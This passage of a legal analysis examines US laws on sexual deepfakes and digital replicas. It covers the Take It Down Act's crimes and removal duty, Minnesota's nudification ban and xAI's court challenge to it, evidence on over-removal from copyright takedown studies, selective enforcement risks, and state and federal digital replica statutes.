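| | Take It Down Act crime (adult victims) | DEFIANCE Act, as the Senate passed it | Minnesota's 2023 civil law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Someone who publishes the fake | Someone who discloses it, solicits and receives it, or makes or keeps it intending to disclose it | Someone who disseminates it |
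| Consent | The victim did not consent | The defendant knew, or recklessly disregarded, that she did not consent | The defendant knew that she did not consent to public dissemination |
| Harm | Intended or actual | Not needed for the fixed sum | Not needed for the civil penalty |
| Sanction | Up to two years in prison | $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault, or else actual damages | Damages, the defendant's profits, legal fees and a penalty of up to $100,000 |

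The DEFIANCE Act would help the student more than any tort does. It would expressly cover a realistic fake regardless of how it is labeled, and she could claim the fixed sum without having to put a dollar value on her humiliation. She might still struggle to find a lawyer, because her classmate may be unable to pay a judgment.

### Why courts upheld laws on genuine images

Almost every state had already made it a crime to share real intimate photographs without consent. Several state supreme courts have upheld such laws against free-speech challenges, though not all for the same reasons.

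In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), a woman got into a man's Facebook account, found nude photographs that another woman had sent him, and posted them on his page. The Vermont Supreme Court declined to recognize a new category of unprotected speech. It applied strict scrutiny but upheld the state's law against disclosing such images without consent because the law was narrow. For example, the law required an intent to harm and exempted matters of public concern. The court still dismissed the charge because the state had not shown that the woman in the photographs could reasonably expect the man to keep them private.

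Illinois's law did not require an intent to harm. Bethany Austin had found nude photographs of a neighbor on a tablet linked to her fiancé's account. After the engagement ended, he told relatives that she was crazy, and she responded with a letter that included the pictures. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to two in *People v. Austin* (2019), but it applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the law protects privacy much as laws against disclosing medical records do.

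The defendant in *State v. Casillas* (2020) used his former girlfriend's passwords to find a video of her having sex with another man, and sent it to 44 people. The Minnesota Supreme Court also refused to treat such material as unprotected speech, but held that the state's law survived strict scrutiny.

### Images that reveal nothing true

Each of these defendants exposed something real that a woman had shown to someone she chose. The student's classmate doesn't know what she looks like undressed, and his picture didn't reveal it to anyone in the chat. The Illinois court's comparison with medical records therefore does not work for deepfakes, because forging a medical record may be cruel but does not disclose anyone's health. A state cannot rely on falsity alone, because *Alvarez* held that false speech does not lose First Amendment protection just for being false.

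The Vermont and Minnesota rulings apply better to fakes, because those courts relied on the damage to victims as well as on the breach of confidence, and a fake can do very similar damage. Megan Hurley, one of three women who testified to Minnesota legislators in February 2026, said she had never taken or exchanged nudes. A man the women knew and trusted had made fake pornography of them and dozens of others. Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt. All three women were supporting a bill, so their accounts are not a representative sample, but even xAI, which later challenged the resulting law, accepted that the state was protecting people from real harm.

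The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, also ruled on a faked sexual image in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). A man had pasted the face of his half-sister, a minor, onto a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. The court held that the image did not automatically lose First Amendment protection, because nobody had abused a child to make it, but upheld his conviction under strict scrutiny because of the harm to the girl. Governments have more latitude to protect children than adults, so the case does not decide the question, but it shows that a court can uphold such a law without any breach of confidence.

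The Take It Down Act's criminal offense will therefore probably survive, largely because of its limits. In July 2025, for example, the television comedy *South Park* broadcast a lifelike fake of President Trump walking naked through a desert. He surely had not consented, but the fake was obviously political satire, which the offense's public-concern element should protect.

### Grok and the tort suits

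In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released an image generator called Grok Imagine with a "Spicy" mode. In late December the social network X, which belongs to the same company, added a feature that let people use Grok to edit pictures others had posted. Many users had it undress women or put them in bikinis, in public replies beneath the women's own photographs. X restricted the feature in January 2026.

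The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that has clashed with Musk, estimated that Grok had created three million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to All Rise News. The estimate extrapolated from a sample and included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. It did not establish how many of the people shown had objected, or were already wearing a swimsuit in the original. The estimate is good evidence that the problem was enormous, but it is a poor guide to how many images were illegal. The Take It Down Act, for instance, covers uncovered intimate areas and sexual acts, so it does not cover a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini.

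According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. In July 2026 xAI sued a user in South Carolina. The company claims to have suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children during 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests.

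Victims have sued xAI instead. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, argued in January 2026 that Grok was defectively designed and a public nuisance. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office lists several more suits in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In a proposed class action in California, five children allege that users turned their photographs into child pornography. Two Arkansas families make similar allegations about daughters under 15. A British member of Parliament who had criticized Musk sued over fake images of her "being chlorophormed and prepared for sexual assault". SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for potential losses from these and other claims.

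These plaintiffs have a defendant they can find and that can pay. Section 230 also protects xAI less than a forum, because Grok generates the image. xAI can reply that the user supplied both the photograph and the request.

Plaintiffs who claim a design defect normally have to show that a safer design was available. xAI may have helped them by telling the court in its Minnesota case that it can turn off individual image-editing features. A judge must also accept that software is a product, as a federal judge in Florida did in 2025 in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies. xAI's other defense, that the user's own wrongdoing caused the injury, is much weaker if xAI knew that thousands of users were doing the same thing.

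A jury in an ordinary negligence case would have to decide whether xAI took reasonable care, but Minnesota's legislature chose a rule that does not consider reasonable care.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, Minnesota was the first state to ban nudification technology outright, though Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at the operators of such tools. Minnesota's bill, HF 1606, passed by a combined vote of 197 to one, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026.

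The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it on their behalf. Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part is that person's. The law also prohibits advertising such a service.

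A person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". At the maximum, a company whose filter failed to block a thousand pictures would owe $500 million.

The ban has no exception for people who consent or for matters of public concern, and an owner can be liable without knowing about or intending the misuse. It exempts only services that require a user's "technical skill", defined as the substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator.

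This law helps victims who cannot identify the maker of a fake far more than the laws on sharing do. It also covers fakes that their makers never share. The attorney general's memorandum compares laws on sharing to setting out buckets in a flooding room without fixing the leak, and relies on evidence that more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

### xAI's examples and the state's replies

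xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July 2026, arguing that the ban is overbroad. Several of its examples depend on the definition of an intimate part, which according to Gizmodo is the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". On that definition, xAI argues, the ban covers shirtless men and people in swimwear.

**Swimwear.** The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that the law protects a person's choice about what to show. A competitive swimmer chose to appear in a Speedo, but a fully dressed man whom software puts into one did not. This explains well what was wrong with the bikini pictures on X, which federal law mostly doesn't cover. But the state also concedes xAI's point, because on its reading a clothing retailer breaks the law when a shopper uploads a selfie in a winter coat to see how she would look in a bikini. The state adds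 that the Minnesota Supreme Court could interpret the definition more narrowly, which would help the retailer but leave the women on X unprotected.

**Consent.** The state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That answers most examples involving couples, but not the example of a woman considering breast reconstruction after cancer surgery, because she can't photograph the result beforehand.

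**Satire.** One of xAI's examples, reproduced by Gizmodo, shows the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The state first replies that the ban fully exempts parody because nobody could reasonably take parody as fact. But the statutory test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted. Viewers can know that Christie never sumo wrestled and still believe that the chest in the image is his.

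The state's second reply is that a satirist who wants an image of a shirtless politician can make one in an application like Photoshop. Satirists would not need this workaround if parody were exempt, and it favors people with training. The professionals at *South Park* could rely on the exemption for technical skill, but an amateur using Grok to make the same joke could not. It is also unclear whether a program like Photoshop still "requires" skill now that it can generate images from a typed request.

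The realism test might also let a company avoid liability by stamping its output with a prominent "AI" watermark. The watermark could stop a reasonable person from believing that the breasts in a picture belong to the woman, but the picture would humiliate her almost as much as one without the watermark.

**Knowledge.** The lawyer Jeff Kosseff told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that xAI has strong arguments, partly because the law applies whatever the provider's state of mind. A company that works hard to prevent nudification can still be liable. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. The justices reasoned that a careful bookseller would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books too. An AI company has the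 same incentive to block more than the law forbids, although, unlike a bookseller, it makes the material with its own software.

The state answers that xAI can obviously identify misuse, since it boasts of how many accounts it has suspended. That is a fair point against xAI, but the law also applies to a small developer whose filter a determined user defeats once. The state also cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court allowed copyright owners to sue distributors of file-sharing software because the distributors had promoted it for infringement. That precedent supports liability for an app that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want", one of the slogans legislators heard about, but not strict liability for everyone else.

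### Is that enough to strike the law down?

xAI wants the court to invalidate the whole law, so it must show that the ban's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state's best argument is about this ratio. Child pornography and obscenity are unprotected, and xAI itself reports tens of thousands of suspected cases of child abuse material. It offers no figures for coloring pages, political jokes or consensual pictures, and the ban does not affect coloring pages at all.

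Other parts of the state's case are weaker. It cites *Casillas* for the claim that genuine "revenge porn" is constitutionally unprotected, although the Minnesota justices upheld the revenge porn law under strict scrutiny. It also argues that the ban is content-neutral because it regulates what a tool can do, as a law on lock picks does. But an official can tell whether Grok has broken this law only by looking at what the picture depicts. The state's narrowest argument is that xAI has no speech of its own at stake and cannot speak for users whose conduct it claims to prohibit.

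A court could reasonably reject xAI's challenge to the whole law and still protect the swimwear retailer in a later case. But the retailer would have to risk a penalty first, and many companies would rather remove the feature. xAI said it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News (2026), and eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* indicates that it did so before the September ruling. Because xAI is suing over a chilling effect, it has a reason to display one, but its caution is believable given a possible penalty of $500,000 a picture.

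The legislature could fix most of these faults and still hold toolmakers liable. An exception for documented consent would cover the shopper and the patient. Liability for companies that know of misuse, or fail to take reasonable precautions against it, would still cover "Undress Any Girl" apps and perhaps Grok in December 2025. California's law on helping deepfake pornography services, which its legislature strengthened in 2025, applies only to those who help knowingly or recklessly. Another Minnesota bill, *SF 5310* (2026), would instead make it a crime to create, possess or share such images without consent. It would punish the right people, but prosecutors would have to identify them first.

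### The case so far

The litigation has so far been mostly about timing. xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July 2026, three days before the ban took effect. The judge refused on 31 July because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law (Frank, 2026, *Order*). In August the U.S. Justice Department, which had prosecuted Strahler, filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

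On 4 September Frank denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the lawsuit. He held that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and wrote that its delay "strongly suggests" there was none. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, and the state's motion to dismiss was already on hold. xAI appealed the same day. Frank also refused to block the law during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

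On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction against the ban while the appeal proceeds, in a single sentence that gave no reasons, as Carmenaty (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Courts usually grant such orders only to a party with a good chance of winning, so the order is a bad sign for the state. But it is unclear whether the judges doubted the ban itself or only Frank's view of the delay. xAI had waited less than three months to ask for an injunction. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's political deepfake law, partly because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

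The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, suggested that it could clarify some of the limits on regulating AI. Until the court rules, the state cannot enforce its new ban against xAI. A Minnesotan whose neighbor uses an app to make a fake nude of her can still sue him if he shares the picture, but the 2023 law gives her no claim if he keeps it to himself.

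## Removal on demand, chilled speech and selective enforcement

Convicting the classmate in case C would not delete the picture. A separate part of the Take It Down Act covers removal, and it applies to hosts that Section 230 otherwise protects even after a victim complains. The criminal offense took effect immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), but platforms had a year to prepare, and their duty began on May 19, 2026.

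### From request to removal

Section 3 of the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* contains the removal rules. They cover any website, app or online service that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for users' own material, and any that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images. Email, broadband providers and sites that consist mainly of material the operator selected, such as a newspaper with a comment section, are exempt. The procedure has four steps:

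1. The person depicted, or someone she authorizes, sends a written request. It must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent.
2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request.
3. By the same deadline it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies".
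4. If it does not "reasonably comply", the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, can act against it. The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

A cropped or mirrored version is not an identical copy, so the victim may have to report it separately. She also has to write to every platform that carries the picture.

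The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith if the circumstances made unlawful publication "apparent", even if the image later turns out to be lawful. It gives the person who posted the image no way to object, does not require the platform to tell them, and sets no penalty for sending a false request.

Section 3 also lacks the criminal offense's exceptions for matters of public concern and for anything a person voluntarily exposed in public. Suppose a newspaper photographs police arresting a topless protester. The newspaper's own website is exempt, but its post on a social network is not. If the protester reports the post, the network has 48 hours to remove the picture, even though publishing it was not a crime. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, similarly observes that the removal system may cover more content than the offense does.

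### What the student gains

The student can send the request herself, without a lawyer. She does not have to know who made the picture, or prove that anyone believed it, that the maker profited from it or that it caused her severe distress. Tort law offers nothing like this, because an American judge will rarely order a deletion before hearing the evidence. The host would also struggle to rely on *Zeran*, which held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it had received complaints. The Act does not amend Section 230, but judges usually let a later, more specific federal statute prevail over an earlier, general one.

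An "AI" label may matter less for a removal request than in a prosecution, because Section 3 covers any "intimate visual depiction", a broader term than the offense's "digital forgery". A host therefore could not safely rely on the label to refuse a request.

Her twelve-person group chat is a harder case. The Act lists messages among the user material it covers and exempts only email, which suggests that messaging apps count. The app's lawyers could argue that a private chat is not a forum that serves the public. If the app uses end-to-end encryption, its operator cannot see the picture. Removal also does not affect copies that her classmates have saved to their phones.

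If the platform ignores her, neither she nor her state's attorney general can sue under the Act. She can complain to the FTC, which opened a website for these complaints on the day enforcement began (FTC, 2026). Four months later, the FTC was still explaining the process to the public in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

The principal gains nothing, because a recording of racist remarks is not an intimate image. The same goes for the actor and the contractor.

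### Why hosts may remove too much

A chilling effect can work through an intermediary. The host fears liability, and someone else loses the chance to speak. Critics of removal duties rely on four premises:

1. A host that leaves up an image it should have removed risks a large penalty.
2. A host that removes a lawful image risks almost nothing.
3. The host cannot tell from an image whether the person in it consented, and it has two days to decide.
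4. Some requests will concern lawful images, through either mistake or malice.

If all four are true, a sensible host will grant nearly every request, including those it ought to refuse. Some hosts may ban nudity altogether to save themselves the work, and some people will stop posting pictures they expect to be taken down. This last effect is the hardest to measure because nobody records what people decide not to post.

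The first premise is weaker than it looks because the Act requires only reasonable compliance, so a host may be able to refuse a doubtful request and record its reasons. The FTC would have to go to court to collect a penalty, and a small forum might well win. But the forum would first have to pay for a lawyer, whereas it could delete the picture for free.

The second premise holds for most hosts. Section 230 already protected good-faith removals, and most platforms' terms let them delete what they like. The main exception is a site that sells lawful pornography, because removing a video reduces both its income and the performer's. If the performer can find out who sent the request, she might be able to sue a rival who lied to get her work deleted, under the ordinary tort of interfering with someone's business.

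The third premise is only half true. A moderator can tell from an image whether it shows nudity, though not whether the person shown consented. If a politician reports a fake that shows him fully clothed and taking a bribe, the moderator can reject the request on sight. This makes the Act much harder to abuse than a removal law that covered every deepfake.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the bill overbroad and said it had "essentially no safeguards". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a similar group, supported the aim of helping victims but objected to the removal system for much the same reasons, and also worried about private encrypted messages. Their best example is a satirical nude of a powerful man, such as *South Park*'s fake of President Trump. Because Section 3 has no public-concern exception, a social network that receives a signed request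 about a clip from that episode must decide for itself whether the First Amendment allows it to refuse.

The Act had far more supporters. Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) counts more than 120 organizations and technology platforms among them, and the House approved the bill by 409 votes to two. The best argument for the 48-hour rule is that the harm may be permanent if a host wrongly leaves up a fake nude, because strangers copy it, whereas a host that wrongly removes a lawful picture can restore it the next week. This is a convincing reason to remove first and investigate afterwards, but the Act does not require the investigation, so a lawful picture comes back only if the platform chooses to restore it.

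### What copyright notices show

The fourth premise is empirical, and the best evidence on it comes from copyright. Since 1998, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) has let hosts avoid liability for users' infringements by removing material when a copyright owner complains.

| | Copyright notice under the DMCA | Request under the Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
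| What the sender declares | Good-faith belief, and authority to act for the owner under penalty of perjury | Good-faith belief |
| The poster's reply | A counter-notice, after which the material returns unless the owner sues | None |
| False claims | The sender is liable for knowing misrepresentation | No penalty in the Act |
| Who can act against the host | The copyright owner | The FTC |

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield worked with a team of law students to examine by hand a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests, drawn from 108 million in a public archive, all from six months of 2013. They found that 28.4 percent raised questions about their validity, and that about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work at all. One notice meant to protect a song by the singer Usher listed the film *House of Usher*.

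In a second sample, of 1,732 requests to remove pictures from Google Image Search, 70 percent were questionable, a higher share than in the first. More than half of the requests came from one person whose claims were all improper, but without her the figure was still 36.8 percent. This sample is the better comparison for intimate images because most of its senders were individuals and small businesses, while large companies' software generated the requests in the first.

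These figures are shares of doubtful requests, not of lawful material removed. A request counted as doubtful if, for example, it failed to identify the copyrighted work clearly, though the page it complained about may still have infringed copyright. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that press reports applied the "almost 30 percent" figure to all notices, when nearly all the notices in the archive had gone to Google. That criticism of the reports is fair, but Urban and colleagues had stated the limitation themselves. They also disclosed Google's funding and wrote that it had no influence on the work. Some other biases would understate the share of doubtful requests, because reviewers generally assumed that a complaint was justified when the page had vanished, and Google had left out some requests that it refused.

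Stanford WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), which draws on interviews with nearly three dozen hosts and notice senders, reports that most of the smaller hosts removed material even when they doubted the claim. Many hosts described people using notices to harass competitors, settle personal disputes or silence critics. Counter-notices were rare, and many hosts had never received one.

Only an experiment with deliberately false complaints can show directly that hosts remove lawful material. CREATe, a copyright research center in Glasgow, lists seven studies of excessive removal and abuse, and two of them, both from 2004, were experiments of this kind. Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, placed an out-of-copyright nineteenth-century text with ten internet providers and then complained about it under a false identity. Seven removed it. Ahlert and colleagues ran a similar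 test with a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British host removed the chapter almost at once, while an American host asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury, and the researchers stopped there. Both experiments were very small and are now old, but the American host's request is still relevant because the Take It Down Act does not require a sender to swear to anything.

It is unclear how far this evidence applies to intimate images. The interviewed hosts feared copyright damages large enough to ruin a company, whereas the FTC can pursue only a few cases. Many of the doubtful image requests involved copyright questions, such as who owned a photograph or whether a use was fair, that do not arise when a woman reports a nude of herself. On the other hand, people who make false reports risk less under the newer law, and platforms have a shorter deadline. Based on the copyright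 studies, platforms will probably remove some lawful images, but the studies are not enough to estimate how many.

Better figures may be slow to arrive because the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse. The FTC takes complaints on its website about platforms that fail to act on valid requests or provide no way to make them. Its records may eventually show how often platforms remove too little, but they will not cover excessive removals.

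Congress could reduce the risk with little harm to victims by penalizing people who knowingly send false requests and by extending the public-concern exception to Section 3. But copying the DMCA's counter-notice would be a mistake, because the student's classmate could claim she had consented, and the picture would go back up unless she sued him. A platform could instead keep the picture down while it considers the poster's objection, and restore it only if a reviewer finds that the request was false.

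### Why selective enforcement is hard to prove

No agency can pursue every violation, so each must choose which ones to pursue. That choice is unconstitutional when officials base it on a forbidden reason, such as the target's race, religion or opinions. Such enforcement also gives the law a second way to chill speech, because a platform may try to avoid becoming a target by removing content that officials dislike.

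A company that suspects selective enforcement must prove both that the agency spared others in a similar position and that it acted from a forbidden motive. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants facing crack-cocaine charges in Los Angeles believed that prosecutors were singling out Black offenders. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they could not see the prosecutors' files until they had some evidence that similar defendants of other races had escaped prosecution, even though much of that evidence would have been in the files.

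Motive is even harder to prove. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted men who failed to register for the draft only if they reported themselves or someone else reported them. Most of those it caught were outspoken opponents of the draft, as officials had expected. The Court upheld the policy because the government had not adopted it to punish protest. The FTC also learns of violations largely from complaints. If supporters of one party filed most of the complaints, enforcement could fall mainly on platforms that party dislikes, and *Wayte* suggests that this alone would not prove an improper motive.

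It is even harder to challenge an agency for sparing those it favors than for targeting those it dislikes. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to act against a violation. A victim whose complaint the FTC ignored would therefore have almost no legal way to make it act.

### One agency and a president's remark

These obstacles matter more for the removal duty than for most laws because only the FTC can enforce it. A copyright owner, by contrast, can sue a host they think is breaking the rules, whatever officials think of that host. The Act also extends the FTC's power to nonprofit organizations, which are normally outside its jurisdiction, so a volunteer-run forum or an online encyclopedia could face the same penalties as Meta.

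In March 2025, before the House voted on the bill, President Trump told Congress that he looked forward to signing it. He said he would use it "for myself too", because nobody was treated worse online than he was. Tech Policy Press's *What Trump Said on Tech at His Address to a Joint Session* calls the remark a quip that could deepen fears that federal enforcers would use the law against speech they dislike. Two weeks later, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners.

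Taken literally, the remark describes something the Act mostly does not allow. The president, like anyone, can report an intimate image of himself, but he cannot use the Act to remove an insult, an unflattering photograph or a fake of him falling asleep in a meeting. Superville reports in *Trump signs Take It Down Act* that Trump also called the publication of intimate images "just terrible" in the same speech, and the remark may have been only a joke. It is evidence of how he thinks about the law, but not that he or the FTC has misused it.

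The most significant warning came from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has long campaigned to make sharing such images a crime. According to a report carried by TechYes, the group said the administration could use the Act to punish enemies while enforcing it laxly against allies. Both would hurt victims, because a law that people see as a political weapon is less useful to a woman who wants her picture deleted.

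The FTC's best-documented steps so far are letters. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the agency sent reminders to many platforms, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, shortly before the deadline. A day after the deadline, it warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. The FTC said these companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal, but according to its template, the letters are not a formal finding.

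The 12 "nudify" websites that the FTC warned are popular targets, but the legal basis for acting against them is debatable. A tool that hands a fake to the user who ordered it may never publish the picture, leaving nothing on its website to remove. The FTC would have to show that these companies either regularly host such images or mainly provide a forum for users. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the FTC threatened penalties. The FTC did not publicly name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether it left out any comparable business.

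Grok is the obvious test of favoritism, because Elon Musk was one of the largest donors to Trump's 2024 campaign. In January 2026, when users were using Grok to undress women in images on X, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* (2026) asked the FTC and others to act against xAI. Representative Madeleine Dean also demanded an investigation. But the removal duty did not begin until May, so the FTC's response that winter cannot show how evenly it enforces that duty. Later that year, the Justice Department sided with xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. That could reflect favoritism, or the view that Minnesota's law, which has real constitutional faults, goes too far. The FTC's reminder to X is only slight evidence of even-handedness, since sending a letter takes little effort.

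Evidence of viewpoint discrimination is stronger outside the Act. Masnick and Bode, who write for Techdirt, a site highly critical of the administration, report that in May 2026 a federal court found that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the organization a month later. They also describe a ruling that former Attorney General Pam Bondi violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms to remove material. These cases involve other powers, so they do not show unequal treatment under the Take It Down Act. But they make the risk more than theoretical, because the FTC alone now decides which hosts have removed too little.

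Congress could let state attorneys general enforce the duty as well. A platform favored by federal officials could then still face state enforcement, and victims would have somewhere else to complain. But platforms would also have more reason to delete doubtful pictures, and state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, could use the power against their own enemies. A less risky reform would be for the FTC to publish how many complaints it receives about each platform and how it responded. If it fined one platform over a few dozen ignored requests and took no action against another that had ignored thousands, the fined platform would have the kind of evidence that the defendants in *Armstrong* lacked.

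## Statutes that give people a right in their digital replica

The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images, so it does not cover a cloned voice used to sell insurance or make racist remarks. Tennessee, California and New York have passed laws that cover some of these fakes by extending the right of publicity to digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would create a similar right nationwide. The last column of the table describes the version introduced in April 2025, and the current bill keeps its broad outline.

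| | Tennessee | California | New York | NO FAKES Act (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncommercial uses | Yes | Only replicas of dead celebrities | Only replicas of dead performers | Yes |
| Liability of toolmakers | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the tool targets specific people |
| Fixed damages | None | At least $10,000 for a dead celebrity's replica | At least $2,000 for a dead performer's replica | $5,000 a work against an individual, $25,000 against most companies |
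| Rights after death | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs keep using them commercially | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| Limits on performers' contracts | None | Some vague replica clauses are unenforceable | The same | Licenses last at most 10 years |

### Tennessee's right in a voice

Tennessee's 1984 publicity statute, which owes much to disputes over Elvis Presley's name and image, protected a person's name, photograph and likeness but not their voice. The ELVIS Act of 2024 added voice, defining it as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. In Tennessee, the actor in case B would not have to argue that a clone of her voice is really her voice, as she might in California. She also would not have to be as well known as Bette Midler.

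The ELVIS Act also applies outside advertising. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that she did not authorize it, can be liable. Suppose the principal lived in Tennessee and her colleague faked the recording in which she pledges a month's salary to a children's hospital. That recording gave her no defamation claim and probably no false light claim. Under the Act, she would need to show only that the voice is recognizably hers and that the colleague knew she had not agreed.

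Tennessee's provision on toolmakers is less clear. It covers anyone who supplies software "the primary purpose or function of which" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. If the tool's main purpose must be unauthorized copying, the law covers a website with a menu of famous singers' voices but not an ordinary cloning service. If it is enough that the tool's main purpose is to produce voices and that some customer used it without permission, every cloning company is liable for its dishonest customers. A court would probably choose the narrower reading, but a small company deciding whether to offer its product in Tennessee cannot be sure of that.

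The Act exempts news, commentary, satire and similar uses, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. The exemption therefore adds no protection and gives satirists little guidance about which uses are lawful.

### Performers' contracts and the dead

California's and New York's digital replica laws mainly protect performers who sign contracts and performers who have died. Since January 2025, both states have refused to enforce some contract clauses that let an employer use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person. A clause is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate for her.

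An audiobook narrator who signed a form granting rights in her voice for every purpose could therefore stop the publisher from using a clone of her voice to narrate its next ten titles. If a lawyer had negotiated the same clause for her, she probably could not. These laws don't restrict strangers, so they would not help the actor in case B, who never signed anything.

California's other law, also in force since January 2025, covers replicas of dead celebrities in films and sound recordings. It defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. A year earlier, a podcast called Dudesy had released a comedy special that imitated the voice of George Carlin, who died in 2008. The special began with a disclosure that it was an AI impersonation. Carlin's estate sued, and the podcast settled within months.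 California's older statute exempted most entertainment, which would have given the podcast a defense. The new law removes that exemption for replicas.

New York's 2021 statute on dead performers was milder. It prohibited replicas in scripted works and live music only if they were likely to make the public think the heirs had approved, and a conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability. In December 2025 the governor signed an amendment that requires the consent of heirs or executors. This requirement is much harder to justify than the original rule as a way to protect the audience from deception.

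### The federal proposal

The case for a federal law owes much to a July 2024 report by the U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas*. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright. It concluded that state laws were too uneven and that existing federal laws, such as copyright and the Lanham Act, were too narrow. It wanted a right for everyone, famous or not, that would cover noncommercial uses and carry fixed damages so that people of modest means could sue. It also recommended limits:

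- People could license their replicas for a few years but never sell the right outright.
- Someone who made a replica and kept it private would not be liable.
- Stronger state laws would survive.
- Courts would weigh free-speech interests case by case, without a fixed list of exceptions.

The NO FAKES Act follows the Office on the first point and departs from it on the last two. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn have promoted versions of the bill since 2023. According to LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the latest, S. 4591, on June 18, 2026, with a substitute text. The vote was unanimous. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a new federal intellectual property right for every individual, and liability for people and companies that produce or distribute unauthorized replicas.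 If production alone is enough for liability, the bill also departs from the Office's second limit.

Blackburn took the bill to the Senate floor on September 30, where Ted Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz had voted with the rest of the committee in June, but he was one of three Republicans who raised First Amendment concerns there, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. A House version of the bill has bipartisan sponsors.

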